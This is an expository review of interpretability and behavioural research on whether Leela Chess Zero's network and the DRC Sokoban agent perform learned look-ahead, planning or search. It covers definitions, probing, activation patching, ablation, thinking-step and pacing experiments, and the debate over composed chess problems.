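# Evidence for learned look-ahead and planning inside game-playing neural networks

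## The question, the two networks and the methods

A chess player who makes a good move may have calculated the opponent's replies and the answers to them, or may have recognised a familiar pattern and known from experience what to do. The move alone may not show which. The same question arises for neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that learn by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. Classical chess programs definitely calculate ahead, because their programmers wrote them to generate lines of play, score the final positions and pick the move that leads to the best outcome the program can force. In a neural network, training changes the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody specifies how the network gets from input to output.

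Some neural networks play games very well without a search program. A version of the network inside the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero, playing on its own, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. An agent named DRC solves nearly all ordinary levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Since 2024, several groups have studied the internals of these two networks to find out how they choose their moves.

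Both answers are plausible at the outset. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from their geometry alone, without representing the capture that follows. They also cite earlier evidence that networks of Leela's general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which fits a large collection of such rules of thumb. But human players and hand-written engines choose moves by looking ahead, and a network trained to play well might have learned to do something similar.

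### Plan, look-ahead, search and amortized heuristic

Much of the argument depends on how planning is defined. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A plan in this sense could be present in a network's internal state without influencing anything, so they also define a causally represented plan, which must meet two conditions. First, a simple model m must be able to read the plan off the internal state with reasonable accuracy, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), where z_t is the network's current internal state, s_k is a later situation in the game, and a_k is the action the agent takes there. Second, if an experimenter edits z_t so that m reads out a different plan, the agent's later actions must change to match.

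Search requires more. Taufeeque and colleagues define a search algorithm as one that generates several plans, which may be partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the plan with the highest value. They allow the evaluation to be rough, so a network might score a plan using heuristics or an incomplete model of the game, without working out the exact position the plan leads to. But they require the network to represent competing plans explicitly and to choose among them.

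Look-ahead is weaker than search. A network looks ahead if it uses representations of future moves to choose its present move, even if it considers only a single line of play. For example, a chess player looks ahead by playing a knight sacrifice after seeing that it forces a pawn capture, after which a rook gives checkmate. The player is searching if they also work out where a queen check would lead and prefer the sacrifice after comparing the two lines. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead, and they state that they did not test whether the network compares different lines.

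Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use "planning" for something in between. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Requiring evaluation goes beyond look-ahead, but an agent could meet the requirement by forming one plan, detecting a fault and repairing it, without ever considering two plans at once. Definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, usually also require an explicit model of the environment. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because nobody built such a model into the agent they study.

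The alternative to all of these is the amortized heuristic, a learned mapping from positions to good moves that gives the answers a search would give without carrying out the search. A search program starts afresh for every position, whereas an amortized system relies on computation done in advance, during training. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) uses the term in this sense in its case study of a chess network that plays without external search and is close to Leela in design and strength.

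The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, the paper that introduced the DRC, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) observe that most definitions of planning concern the mechanism (explicit look-ahead) and not the effect (foresight). They ask whether a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They take what they call a behaviourist approach, asking whether the agent does the things a planner would do. The later studies returned to the mechanism, but not everyone accepts that the boundary exists. In the discussion of a critical blog post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, one participant doubted that it would even be meaningful to classify what Leela does as either pattern recognition or reasoning.

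Still, the accounts lead to different expectations about the network's internals. If Leela had only rules of thumb about the current position, we would have no particular reason to expect its internal numbers to encode the move it will make two turns later, and even less reason to expect its current choice to get worse when an experimenter disturbs that encoding.

### The chess network and its training

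Leela Chess Zero normally combines two parts, a neural network and a program for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores lines of play under the network's guidance. The network has two outputs. Its policy head assigns a probability to each legal move, and its value head predicts whether the player to move will win, draw or lose. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the parts fit together. The search starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, at every position s taking the move a with the largest value of

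Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has evaluated below that move, P is the probability from the policy head, N counts how often the search has already tried the move, and c is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The sum runs over all legal moves b. The first term favours moves with a high average evaluation, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has tried relatively little. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages the result into Q for every move along the path. After many such walks, the engine plays the move it has visited most often from the position where the search began.

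These visit counts also serve as the training target for the policy head. If the search makes 600 of its 800 visits to one move, the target probability for that move is 0.75. The value head learns from the final result of the game. Jenner and colleagues add that the network they studied was trained by supervised learning on search results from an earlier model, rather than in a loop with its own search. The objective is much the same either way. Leela's policy learned to predict, in one pass and from the position alone, how a tree search would distribute its visits among the moves after many evaluations.

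This makes Leela very nearly the hypothetical case that Guez and colleagues raised, a network that learns to reproduce a planner's output. Skilful play is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, because training rewards matching the visit counts, however the network does it. A perfect amortized heuristic would match them, and so would an internal search, if fifteen layers have room for one.

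In the studies of its internals, "Leela" means this network alone, running once per position without MCTS. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report approximately 95 million for the same network. A language model has one position in its sequence for each word or piece of a word, whereas Leela has one for each of the 64 squares of the board. At every layer, it keeps a list of 768 numbers (the activations) for each square. This design makes the network fairly easy to study, because an experimenter can examine the activations for one square at one layer, such as h4 after layer 10, and Jenner and colleagues consistently found that the activations on a square relate to that square in a meaningful way.

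Information moves between squares through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads (360 in total), and each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that determine how much each square takes in from every other square. Any square can draw on any other, unlike in a language model that reads only backwards from the current word. Between the attention steps, each square's activations also pass through a small network. This network is narrower than is usual in transformers, so Leela relies unusually heavily on attention. Some chess knowledge is built into the input, which lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move on an empty board. The input also always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

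The policy head, at the end of the network, scores each move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves (the source square) and the square where it lands (the target square). It multiplies a vector from one square with a vector from the other, discards illegal moves, and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. From this, Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that if the network stores its present move on that move's source and target squares, it may also store future moves on theirs.

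In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. This is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Chess players would call each of these turns a half-move, but researchers studying Leela call each one a move, so the rook's mate is the 3rd move even though it is White's second turn. If the hypothesis is right, the activations on h4 should carry information about the rook before the knight moves.

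The original network receives the current position and the seven before it. This made experiments with slightly altered boards difficult, because an altered board has no plausible history. In most cases the history made little difference to the output, but in some it changed the output a lot for no clear reason. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network, training it a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history, and ran all their experiments on this version with no history supplied. It solved puzzles as well as the original and was competitive in games against it. They also had the impression that attention heads they had already interpreted kept their functions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, built on their analysis of Leela. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network for most of their work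 and recovered the missing histories by replaying the games the puzzles came from. Results from the two versions should be comparable, although the weights are not identical.

### Sokoban

The second setting is a one-player puzzle. An agent moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and has to get four boxes onto four target squares. It can push boxes but not pull them. When the agent moves into a box, both move one square in that direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither moves.

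The last rule makes the game hard. A box pushed into a corner can never be moved again, so the level is lost if the corner is not a target. A less obvious mistake is to push a box onto the nearest target when it will permanently block a corridor that another box has to pass through. The agent receives a reward for each box it places on a target, so a short-sighted policy will tend to make this mistake. Whether a first push is good may depend on where the last box has to go, thirty or more steps later.

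Sokoban in its general form is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. That result concerns boards of any size, not the levels in these experiments, which have an 8×8 playing area. Taufeeque and colleagues report that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes on a single processor to find an optimal solution to one of these levels. The levels come from Boxoban, a computer-generated collection whose easiest set, "unfiltered", has 900,000 training levels. Its two harder sets, "medium" and "hard", contain levels that trained agents had failed to solve. With so many layouts, an agent cannot get far by memorising solutions and has to handle levels it has never seen.

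### The Sokoban agents

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it carries a memory from one time step to the next, and learned gates control what it keeps and what it overwrites. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and updates each cell from the cells around it. In the DRC, the grid has the shape of the Sokoban board, and each square has its own memory of 32 numbers (channels) in each layer. As with Leela, this lets researchers look for information about a square at that square's position in the network.

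Most of the studies use the DRC(3,3). The first 3 is the number of ConvLSTM layers, and the second is the number of ticks, or passes through all the layers, before each action. Every tick uses the same weights, and the third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence per action. A 3×3 filter carries information only one square at a time, so the designers added a shortcut that summarises each channel over the whole board and sends the summary to every square. After the last tick, a final block of the network turns the memory into probabilities for the possible actions and an estimate of future reward.

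The DRC's memory persists between actions, so each step can use the results of earlier computation. Comparing its nine layers with Leela's fifteen is therefore misleading. An experimenter can exploit this memory by adding thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same observation again while the environment ignores its chosen action. Guez and colleagues found that adding such steps at the start of a level let the agent solve more levels.

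Leela was trained to imitate a planner's answers, but the DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning. It has no simulator of the game, no component dedicated to predicting the next state of the board, and no search results to copy. It acts and collects rewards and penalties, and the training algorithm makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the agent estimated. Any planning in a DRC must therefore have arisen because it helped to earn reward.

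Two groups trained the DRC(3,3) agents at the centre of this research: Bush and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, and Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. Both groups followed the method of Guez and colleagues and used the same unfiltered training levels, but their agents are not identical.

| | Cambridge agent (Bush and colleagues) | FAR.AI agent (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
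|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid of symbols; each square is in one of seven states | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square, with a border of wall |
| Length of training | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Actions | Four directions, or stay put | Four directions |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The FAR.AI agent has 1.29 million parameters, about one-hundredth of Leela's size, and had eight times as much training as the Cambridge agent. Its penalty for each step is also ten times as large as the Cambridge agent's, and it cannot stand still, so any time it spends without making progress noticeably reduces its reward. A finding that holds in both agents therefore holds across different input formats, training lengths and rewards. This is a useful check but not a fully independent one, because the agents share an architecture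 and one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI, co-wrote both papers.

FAR.AI researchers later analyzed the DRC(3,3)'s individual channels and weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which also gives the gate equations.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many positions, records its activations, and labels each record with the fact of interest. For Sokoban, the label might be the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off a given square (up, down, left, right, or never), which the researcher can fill in once the level is over. The probe learns a set of weights for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest weighted sum of activations. It has to be simple, because a complex probe might solve the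 puzzle itself rather than read the answer from the activations. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues use only the 32 activations at a single square in one layer and have 160 parameters. Researchers also train control probes to check for this problem. Bush and colleagues trained some on the raw picture of the board, and Jenner and colleagues trained some on a copy of Leela with random weights. If a control does nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe's accuracy is only weak evidence about what the network learned in training.

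Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds in its activations, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out. The knight move and the rook mate in the puzzle above go together, so a network that had chosen the knight move for other reasons might still carry a trace of the rook mate that affects nothing. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the output.

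Activation patching is an intervention that replaces activations in one run of a network with activations from another. The experimenter starts from a "clean" position and makes a "corrupted" version with one small change, such as an extra pawn. The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted position and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean position but overwrites the activations at one place, such as the square h4 after layer 10, with the saved ones. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, that place held information that the network used and that differs between the two positions. Patching has no effect where both runs produce the same activations, even if the place is important.

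The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of corruption. An extra pawn attacking the knight's landing square would obviously spoil the move, and patching would then reveal the parts of the network that detect attacked squares. Jenner and colleagues wanted subtler changes and used a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, to find them. For each puzzle they generated candidates, typically a few hundred, by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the formerly best move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it. They excluded changes that made the position much better for the player to move, since these often create a different, stronger move. From the remaining candidates they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The idea is that such a change would affect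 a deeper computation but not a shallow heuristic. This is reasonable, but it biases the test towards anything Leela can do that the weak network cannot, and look-ahead is only one possible example.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter sets an activation, an attention entry or a weight to zero, or to its average, instead of borrowing a value from another run. It can, however, target a precise route between squares. Zeroing the one entry through which g6 draws on h4 in a particular attention head blocks that path and leaves both squares otherwise intact, so it tests whether information has to travel from h4 to g6 there. But zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal operation, and the network can fail merely because the value is unusual. Experimenters can check for this by doing comparable damage elsewhere. If zeroing a single entry hurts performance far more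 than zeroing all the other entries in the same head, general disruption is a poor explanation.

For Leela, the usual measure of damage is the fall in the log odds of the correct move. If the network gives that move probability p, its log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). In one of the patching experiments of Jenner and colleagues, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size would lower a move's probability from 50%, where the log odds are 0, to about 13%.

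A given reduction in log-odds always divides the odds by the same factor, here about 6.6, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A move that began at 90% would fall to 58% and remain the network's first choice, while one that began at 99% would fall only to 94%. A large reduction therefore shows that the network's confidence depended on the component, but not necessarily that the network would have played a different move. The main measure for the Sokoban agents is closer to behaviour. Researchers edit the plan that a probe reads out and count how often the agent then acts on the edited version.

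## How the networks behave with more time and on hard problems

Before anyone studied the internals of these networks, the argument that they plan was based on their behavior. Guez and colleagues reasoned that an agent able to plan should have three observable properties. It should handle new situations, because a planner can work out each case, whereas a simple learned mapping will struggle to cover an enormous number of layouts. It should learn from fairly little data, since the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also perform better when it has more time to compute before acting.

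### The DRC against agents built to plan

They compared the DRC(3,3) with several agents that had some built-in planning structure. The imagination-augmented agent (I2A) learns a model of the game and rolls it forward, here for 15 steps, before acting. ATreeC arranges its computation as a small tree of possible actions. A value iteration network (VIN) repeats an update that mirrors a classical planning method. They also tested general-purpose networks with no planning structure, including two image-processing networks (a ResNet and a plain CNN) that keep no memory from one action to the next. The table gives the share of unseen, unfiltered Sokoban levels that each agent solved at two points in training.

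| Agent | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model, rolled forward | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of actions | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value updates | 12% | 56% |

The I2A figure may slightly understate its performance. The score originally reported was 90%, but that version used a model of the game trained in advance and unlimited newly generated levels. Built-in structure also helped when it closely matched the problem. In a simple navigation task on a 32×32 grid, the VIN solved 80% of layouts after a million steps, while the DRC solved only 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99% against 97%.

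The ResNet reaches a 96% solve rate even though it has to start from scratch at every action, so a high solve rate alone is weak evidence of planning over time. The difference between the ResNet and the DRC is much clearer on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained both networks for two billion steps and found that the ResNet was close to the DRC on unfiltered levels (97.9% against 99.3%) but well behind on medium ones (59.4% against 76.6%).

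To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The DRC(3,3)'s success rate was then 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. If the larger network were using its extra capacity to memorise solutions, one would expect it to have the larger gap.

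They also tried levels with more boxes than the four the agents had trained on. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, while the I2A's designers had reported a loss of 34% in the same setup. Bush and colleagues regard this as what we would expect from a planning mechanism, because a procedure that looks for routes between boxes and targets should work just as well with a few more of each. That seems right, but local rules about pushing boxes would also carry over to a more crowded board, since a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square. The DRC(1,1) is convolutional too, yet its performance fell much more, so whatever carries over seems to depend on the larger network's additional computation.

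Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A DRC with nine layers and one tick, trained on medium levels, solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a DRC with one layer and one tick solved 94% but took ten hours, about twelve times as long.

### What extra thinking steps change

To test the third property, Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. The solve rate rose by about 5% across five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels. An LSTM without the grid-shaped memory did not benefit. Since the agent receives no new information during these steps, the improvement has to come from further computation on the same input.

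Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced this effect and investigated its cause. On medium levels, six thinking steps raised their agent's solve rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that the agent could solve only with more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions.

The most informative levels are those that the agent fails without thinking steps but solves with six. On these levels, the agent without thinking steps gets its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than its average over all levels. In one example, it pushes a box one square to the right, then blocks the way for a third box while trying to bring a second to its target. With six thinking steps, it moves the second box first and leaves room for the others. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing a greedy first push that cannot be undone.

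Extra thinking time does not always help. In another level, it removes some pointless walking back and forth before the first push, but in a third it leads the agent to handle the boxes in a less efficient order, so the solution takes longer. The effect also changes during training. Most of the benefit appears within the first 70 million steps. It grows a little until about 200 million, then stays roughly level on hard puzzles and slowly declines on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learns better heuristics for when to think on medium puzzles, and so gains less from extra time that an experimenter imposes.

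A gain from extra time could come from a search that examines more possibilities, but it could also come from a simpler process. Because the DRC's filters pass information only one square at a time, a rule that traces a route square by square would also work better with more passes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan they could read from the network's memory improved during thinking steps, but that the number of steps a level needed was not related to how much computation A* search needed to solve it.

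The network also benefits from only a limited amount of thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their agent's final block with a simple readout that works at any board size, so that they could run the agent on boards larger than it was built for. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. For most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat and more gave no further benefit. The agent needed 128 steps to solve one level, but it solved another with up to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more.

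They then built a series of long but straightforward levels in which the agent has to push boxes through zig-zag corridors. It solved every level up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how much time it had. A complete search program would solve these levels given enough time. Some of the failures may come from the replacement readout, which chose the same action as the original block only 77.9% of the time on medium levels. But on the zig-zags the agent pushes boxes through some of the corridors and then cannot find the rest of the way, which looks more like a limit on the length of route the network can work out.

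### Pacing in cycles

In normal play, the FAR.AI agent gets no thinking steps and cannot stand still, but it sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training encourages it because it gives the network time to finish its plan. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but completing a level earns 10, so a few extra steps can be worthwhile if they prevent an irreversible mistake.

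They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when thinking should be most useful, but timing alone is weak evidence, so they ran two main tests.

In the first test, the researchers measured the plan by using a probe to predict where the boxes would go and scoring its predictions against what the agent later did. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100% and falls if the probe predicts moves that never happen or misses ones that do. Plans improve over the course of a level anyway, so the researchers compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of a different episode in which the agent was not pacing. On hard levels, the score rose 60% faster during cycles (0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise). The plan also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

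The faster improvement may partly reflect a lower starting point, because plans were considerably worse at the start of cycles (51%) than at the matched steps (68%) and so had more room to improve. The test shows that the agent tends to pace when its plan is unfinished and that the plan improves while it does so, but it cannot show that the agent paces for that purpose.

The second test examines more directly whether the agent walks in circles to gain time. The researchers trained new agents that could also wait for a turn. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, while waiting carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the agent. If the original agent circles to gain time, an agent with a lower penalty for waiting should wait instead, but it should not use more extra turns in total, because every turn is still penalized. The results roughly matched this prediction. Agents waited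 more when the penalty for waiting was lower, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or waiting stayed about constant, with a slight decrease.

Forcing the original agent to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In a second experiment, the researchers intervened just before a cycle and gave the agent as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. It then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Thirty steps is the median solution length in the unfiltered training set, so in many cases thinking steps could replace the cycle without changing the rest of the solution.

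These results are good evidence that most pacing serves as thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues call it deliberate, which may be too strong. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle scored only 31%, against 13% for a constant guess, and they conclude that the network probably does not represent that it is pacing. A simpler explanation would be that the agent drifts when its unfinished plan does not favour any push strongly enough, and that training never removed the drift because it is useful. Some cycles are unrelated to planning. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it circles until time runs out, so the researchers had to exclude cycles after the last box placement.

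### How strong chess networks are without tree search

There is no equivalent experiment for Leela. It computes each move in one pass and keeps no memory afterwards, so showing it the same position again produces the same answer. The behavioural evidence has to come from how well such networks play and where they fail.

The best-known demonstration came from Google DeepMind in 2024. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that the team used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move separately, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. The team also ran a tournament that included Leela and its predecessor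 AlphaZero, each with and without MCTS. The puzzle column counts only puzzles where the player found the whole sequence of moves.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
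| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

This Leela network is an older convolutional one, not the transformer whose internals later studies examined. The figures are Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. Leela gains 566 points from search, so it should score roughly 96% against the version without search.

The transformer's Lichess rating was 2895 in fast games against humans, which the team called grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The team suggests that humans resign lost positions where programs play on, that ratings earned against humans and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. The network also sometimes failed to finish games it had practically won. Stockfish's labels scored every forced mate at 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network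 could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To work around this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were above 99%, so the Lichess player was not entirely free of search in won positions.

Memorisation cannot explain the result. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, and almost every full game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The team also varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed, because a network that unrolls a search across its layers might search further with more of them. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. If the network does search this way, going from 16 layers to 32 did not help it search further.

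Newer networks are somewhat stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a 191-million-parameter transformer built for Leela. It rated 2374 on a scale that fixes the DeepMind network at 2299, and used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move. They also had it play by trying each legal move and choosing the one that led to the best value estimate, which is an external search one move deep. This raised the rating to 2466 and cut the share of failed puzzles from 6.5% to 2.8%. So even a very shallow external search improves on the policy's single pass.

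Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, continued training the same network by letting it play itself without search. The best version gained about 17 rating points. They describe such networks as reaching master rather than grandmaster strength, because nobody has tested one at classical time controls. A version they trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of their large puzzle set, up from 93.9%, but lost about 260 rating points in play. This matters for research on Leela's internals, most of which uses puzzles, because even a complete account of how a network solves tactical puzzles might explain only part of how it plays.

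Full engines remain far ahead. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a computer rating list in April 2026 had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela with search at 3444, though that scale is not comparable with the ones above. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. The same network rated 1658 when it played from its policy alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A single pass through a network is therefore a poor substitute for a large search, but a network could look a few moves ahead along one line and still leave a gap of this size.

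### Deep mates and unfamiliar positions

If a network looks ahead, problems should get harder as the solution gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues measured this on forced mates from Lichess, mostly using a test set from Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. Before any further training, the Leela network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

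Some of this decline comes from the scoring, since the network has to find every move of the line and a longer line offers more chances to go wrong. But after a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, which the network evaluates anew. If that position is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the accuracy on the first move alone is roughly 58.0 divided by 77.2, or 75%. The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that first moves get harder to find as the mate gets deeper. A network with limited look-ahead would show this trend, but so would one that had learned many patterns and had seen fewer examples of the longer ones.

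Occasionally the network fails to rank a very simple move first. In a position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network assigned this move 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. A program that checked every legal move for mate would never do this. The example shouldn't be given too much weight, though, because the network almost never gets a mate in one wrong, and Leela's training gives it little reason to prefer a fast win to a slow one.

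Researchers can also test a network on kinds of position that were absent from its training data. A search program should handle these because the rules of chess still apply, while learned patterns may not. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves and excluded certain kinds of position from the training data, such as boards with three white queens. The network found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kinds, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones.

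Against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. On Lichess, where many of its opponents were human, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Stockfish searches the same way in both variants, whereas humans, like the network, lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960. This fits the idea that the network relies on learned patterns more than a search engine does. But it is a much weaker player than Leela, so the result may not apply to Leela.

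### A test on composed chess problems

The most direct behavioural challenge to the look-ahead claim about Leela came from the critical blog post on learned search by the LessWrong user p.b. Its main idea was to use the value head to check the policy head. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, its value head should also predict a win. If it picks the move because the position resembles others where such moves worked, the predicted chance of winning could be moderate or low. The wider argument behind this test is that Leela might recognise patterns spanning several moves.

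p.b. used composed chess problems, which are puzzles invented by people and rarely look like positions from real games. Their solutions are usually surprising, so they should be hard to guess, and the positions are unfamiliar, so a network that generalises poorly should struggle with them. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, then removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. White moves first and wins in all of them.

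Most of these problems were still unsuitable. In a typical "mate in three" composition, White is so far ahead that almost any move wins, and the hard part is finding the fastest win, which Leela never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. This is impressive, since a typical position has around 30 legal moves, but the pattern of results did not look like calculation. If anything, Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. The reason, p.b. suggested, may be that composers of short problems have to put all their ingenuity into the first move. Leela's predicted probability of winning averaged around 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and around 30% for those it missed.

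p.b. looked at the full distributions as well as the averages, and found no large difference between solved and unsolved problems and no sign of a group where the predicted chance of winning jumped. The averages alone could not rule out such a group. If Leela had fully calculated one in seven of the solved problems and given those a 100% chance of winning, and had given the rest the same 30% as the unsolved ones, the average for solved problems would also have been 40%. The predicted chance of winning did depend heavily on material. When White was too far behind in pieces, it fell to about zero, even though White had a forced win and Leela had chosen the move that started it.

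Erik Jenner, the lead author of the original look-ahead study, replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela. He thought Leela often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move was a natural one to try even without knowing why it worked. The look-ahead study had tried to avoid such cases by discarding puzzles whose first move a much weaker network could also find, so a correct answer to one of the remaining puzzles was better evidence that Leela had noticed the tactic.

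If Jenner is right, Leela guessed the move, so the low win probabilities are to be expected. That would explain the results without showing that Leela never looks ahead. But it would also mean that Leela can, at least fairly often, find the correct first move of a difficult combination without calculating it. p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network as well, but worried about the opposite objection, that this would select problems that are hard for networks in general and then show that they are also hard for a bigger network.

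The contrast with the Lichess mates above probably has similar causes. The Lichess mates came from real games and the network had to find the whole line, whereas p.b. used problems made to be strange and scored only the first move. The two sets of results are hard to combine into a single curve showing how difficulty changes with depth.

The two disagreed less than their titles suggest. p.b. accepted that the data also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on look-ahead, but still thought one could rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but objected to "ruling out" a larger part on the basis of such unusual problems. p.b. also proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach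 checkmate, since a general look-ahead procedure should adapt to them quickly. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so even a clear result might not settle the disagreement.

### What behaviour alone can rule out

Neither network can be using a stored table of answers, since both perform well on positions that were not in their training data. The DRC also can't be using a fixed mapping from the picture of the board to an action, because its success on a given level depends on how many times it has processed the same picture. Neither network behaves like a complete search to the depth these problems require. Such a search would not miss four in ten mate-in-five problems or fail a simple zig-zag because the board is one square wider.

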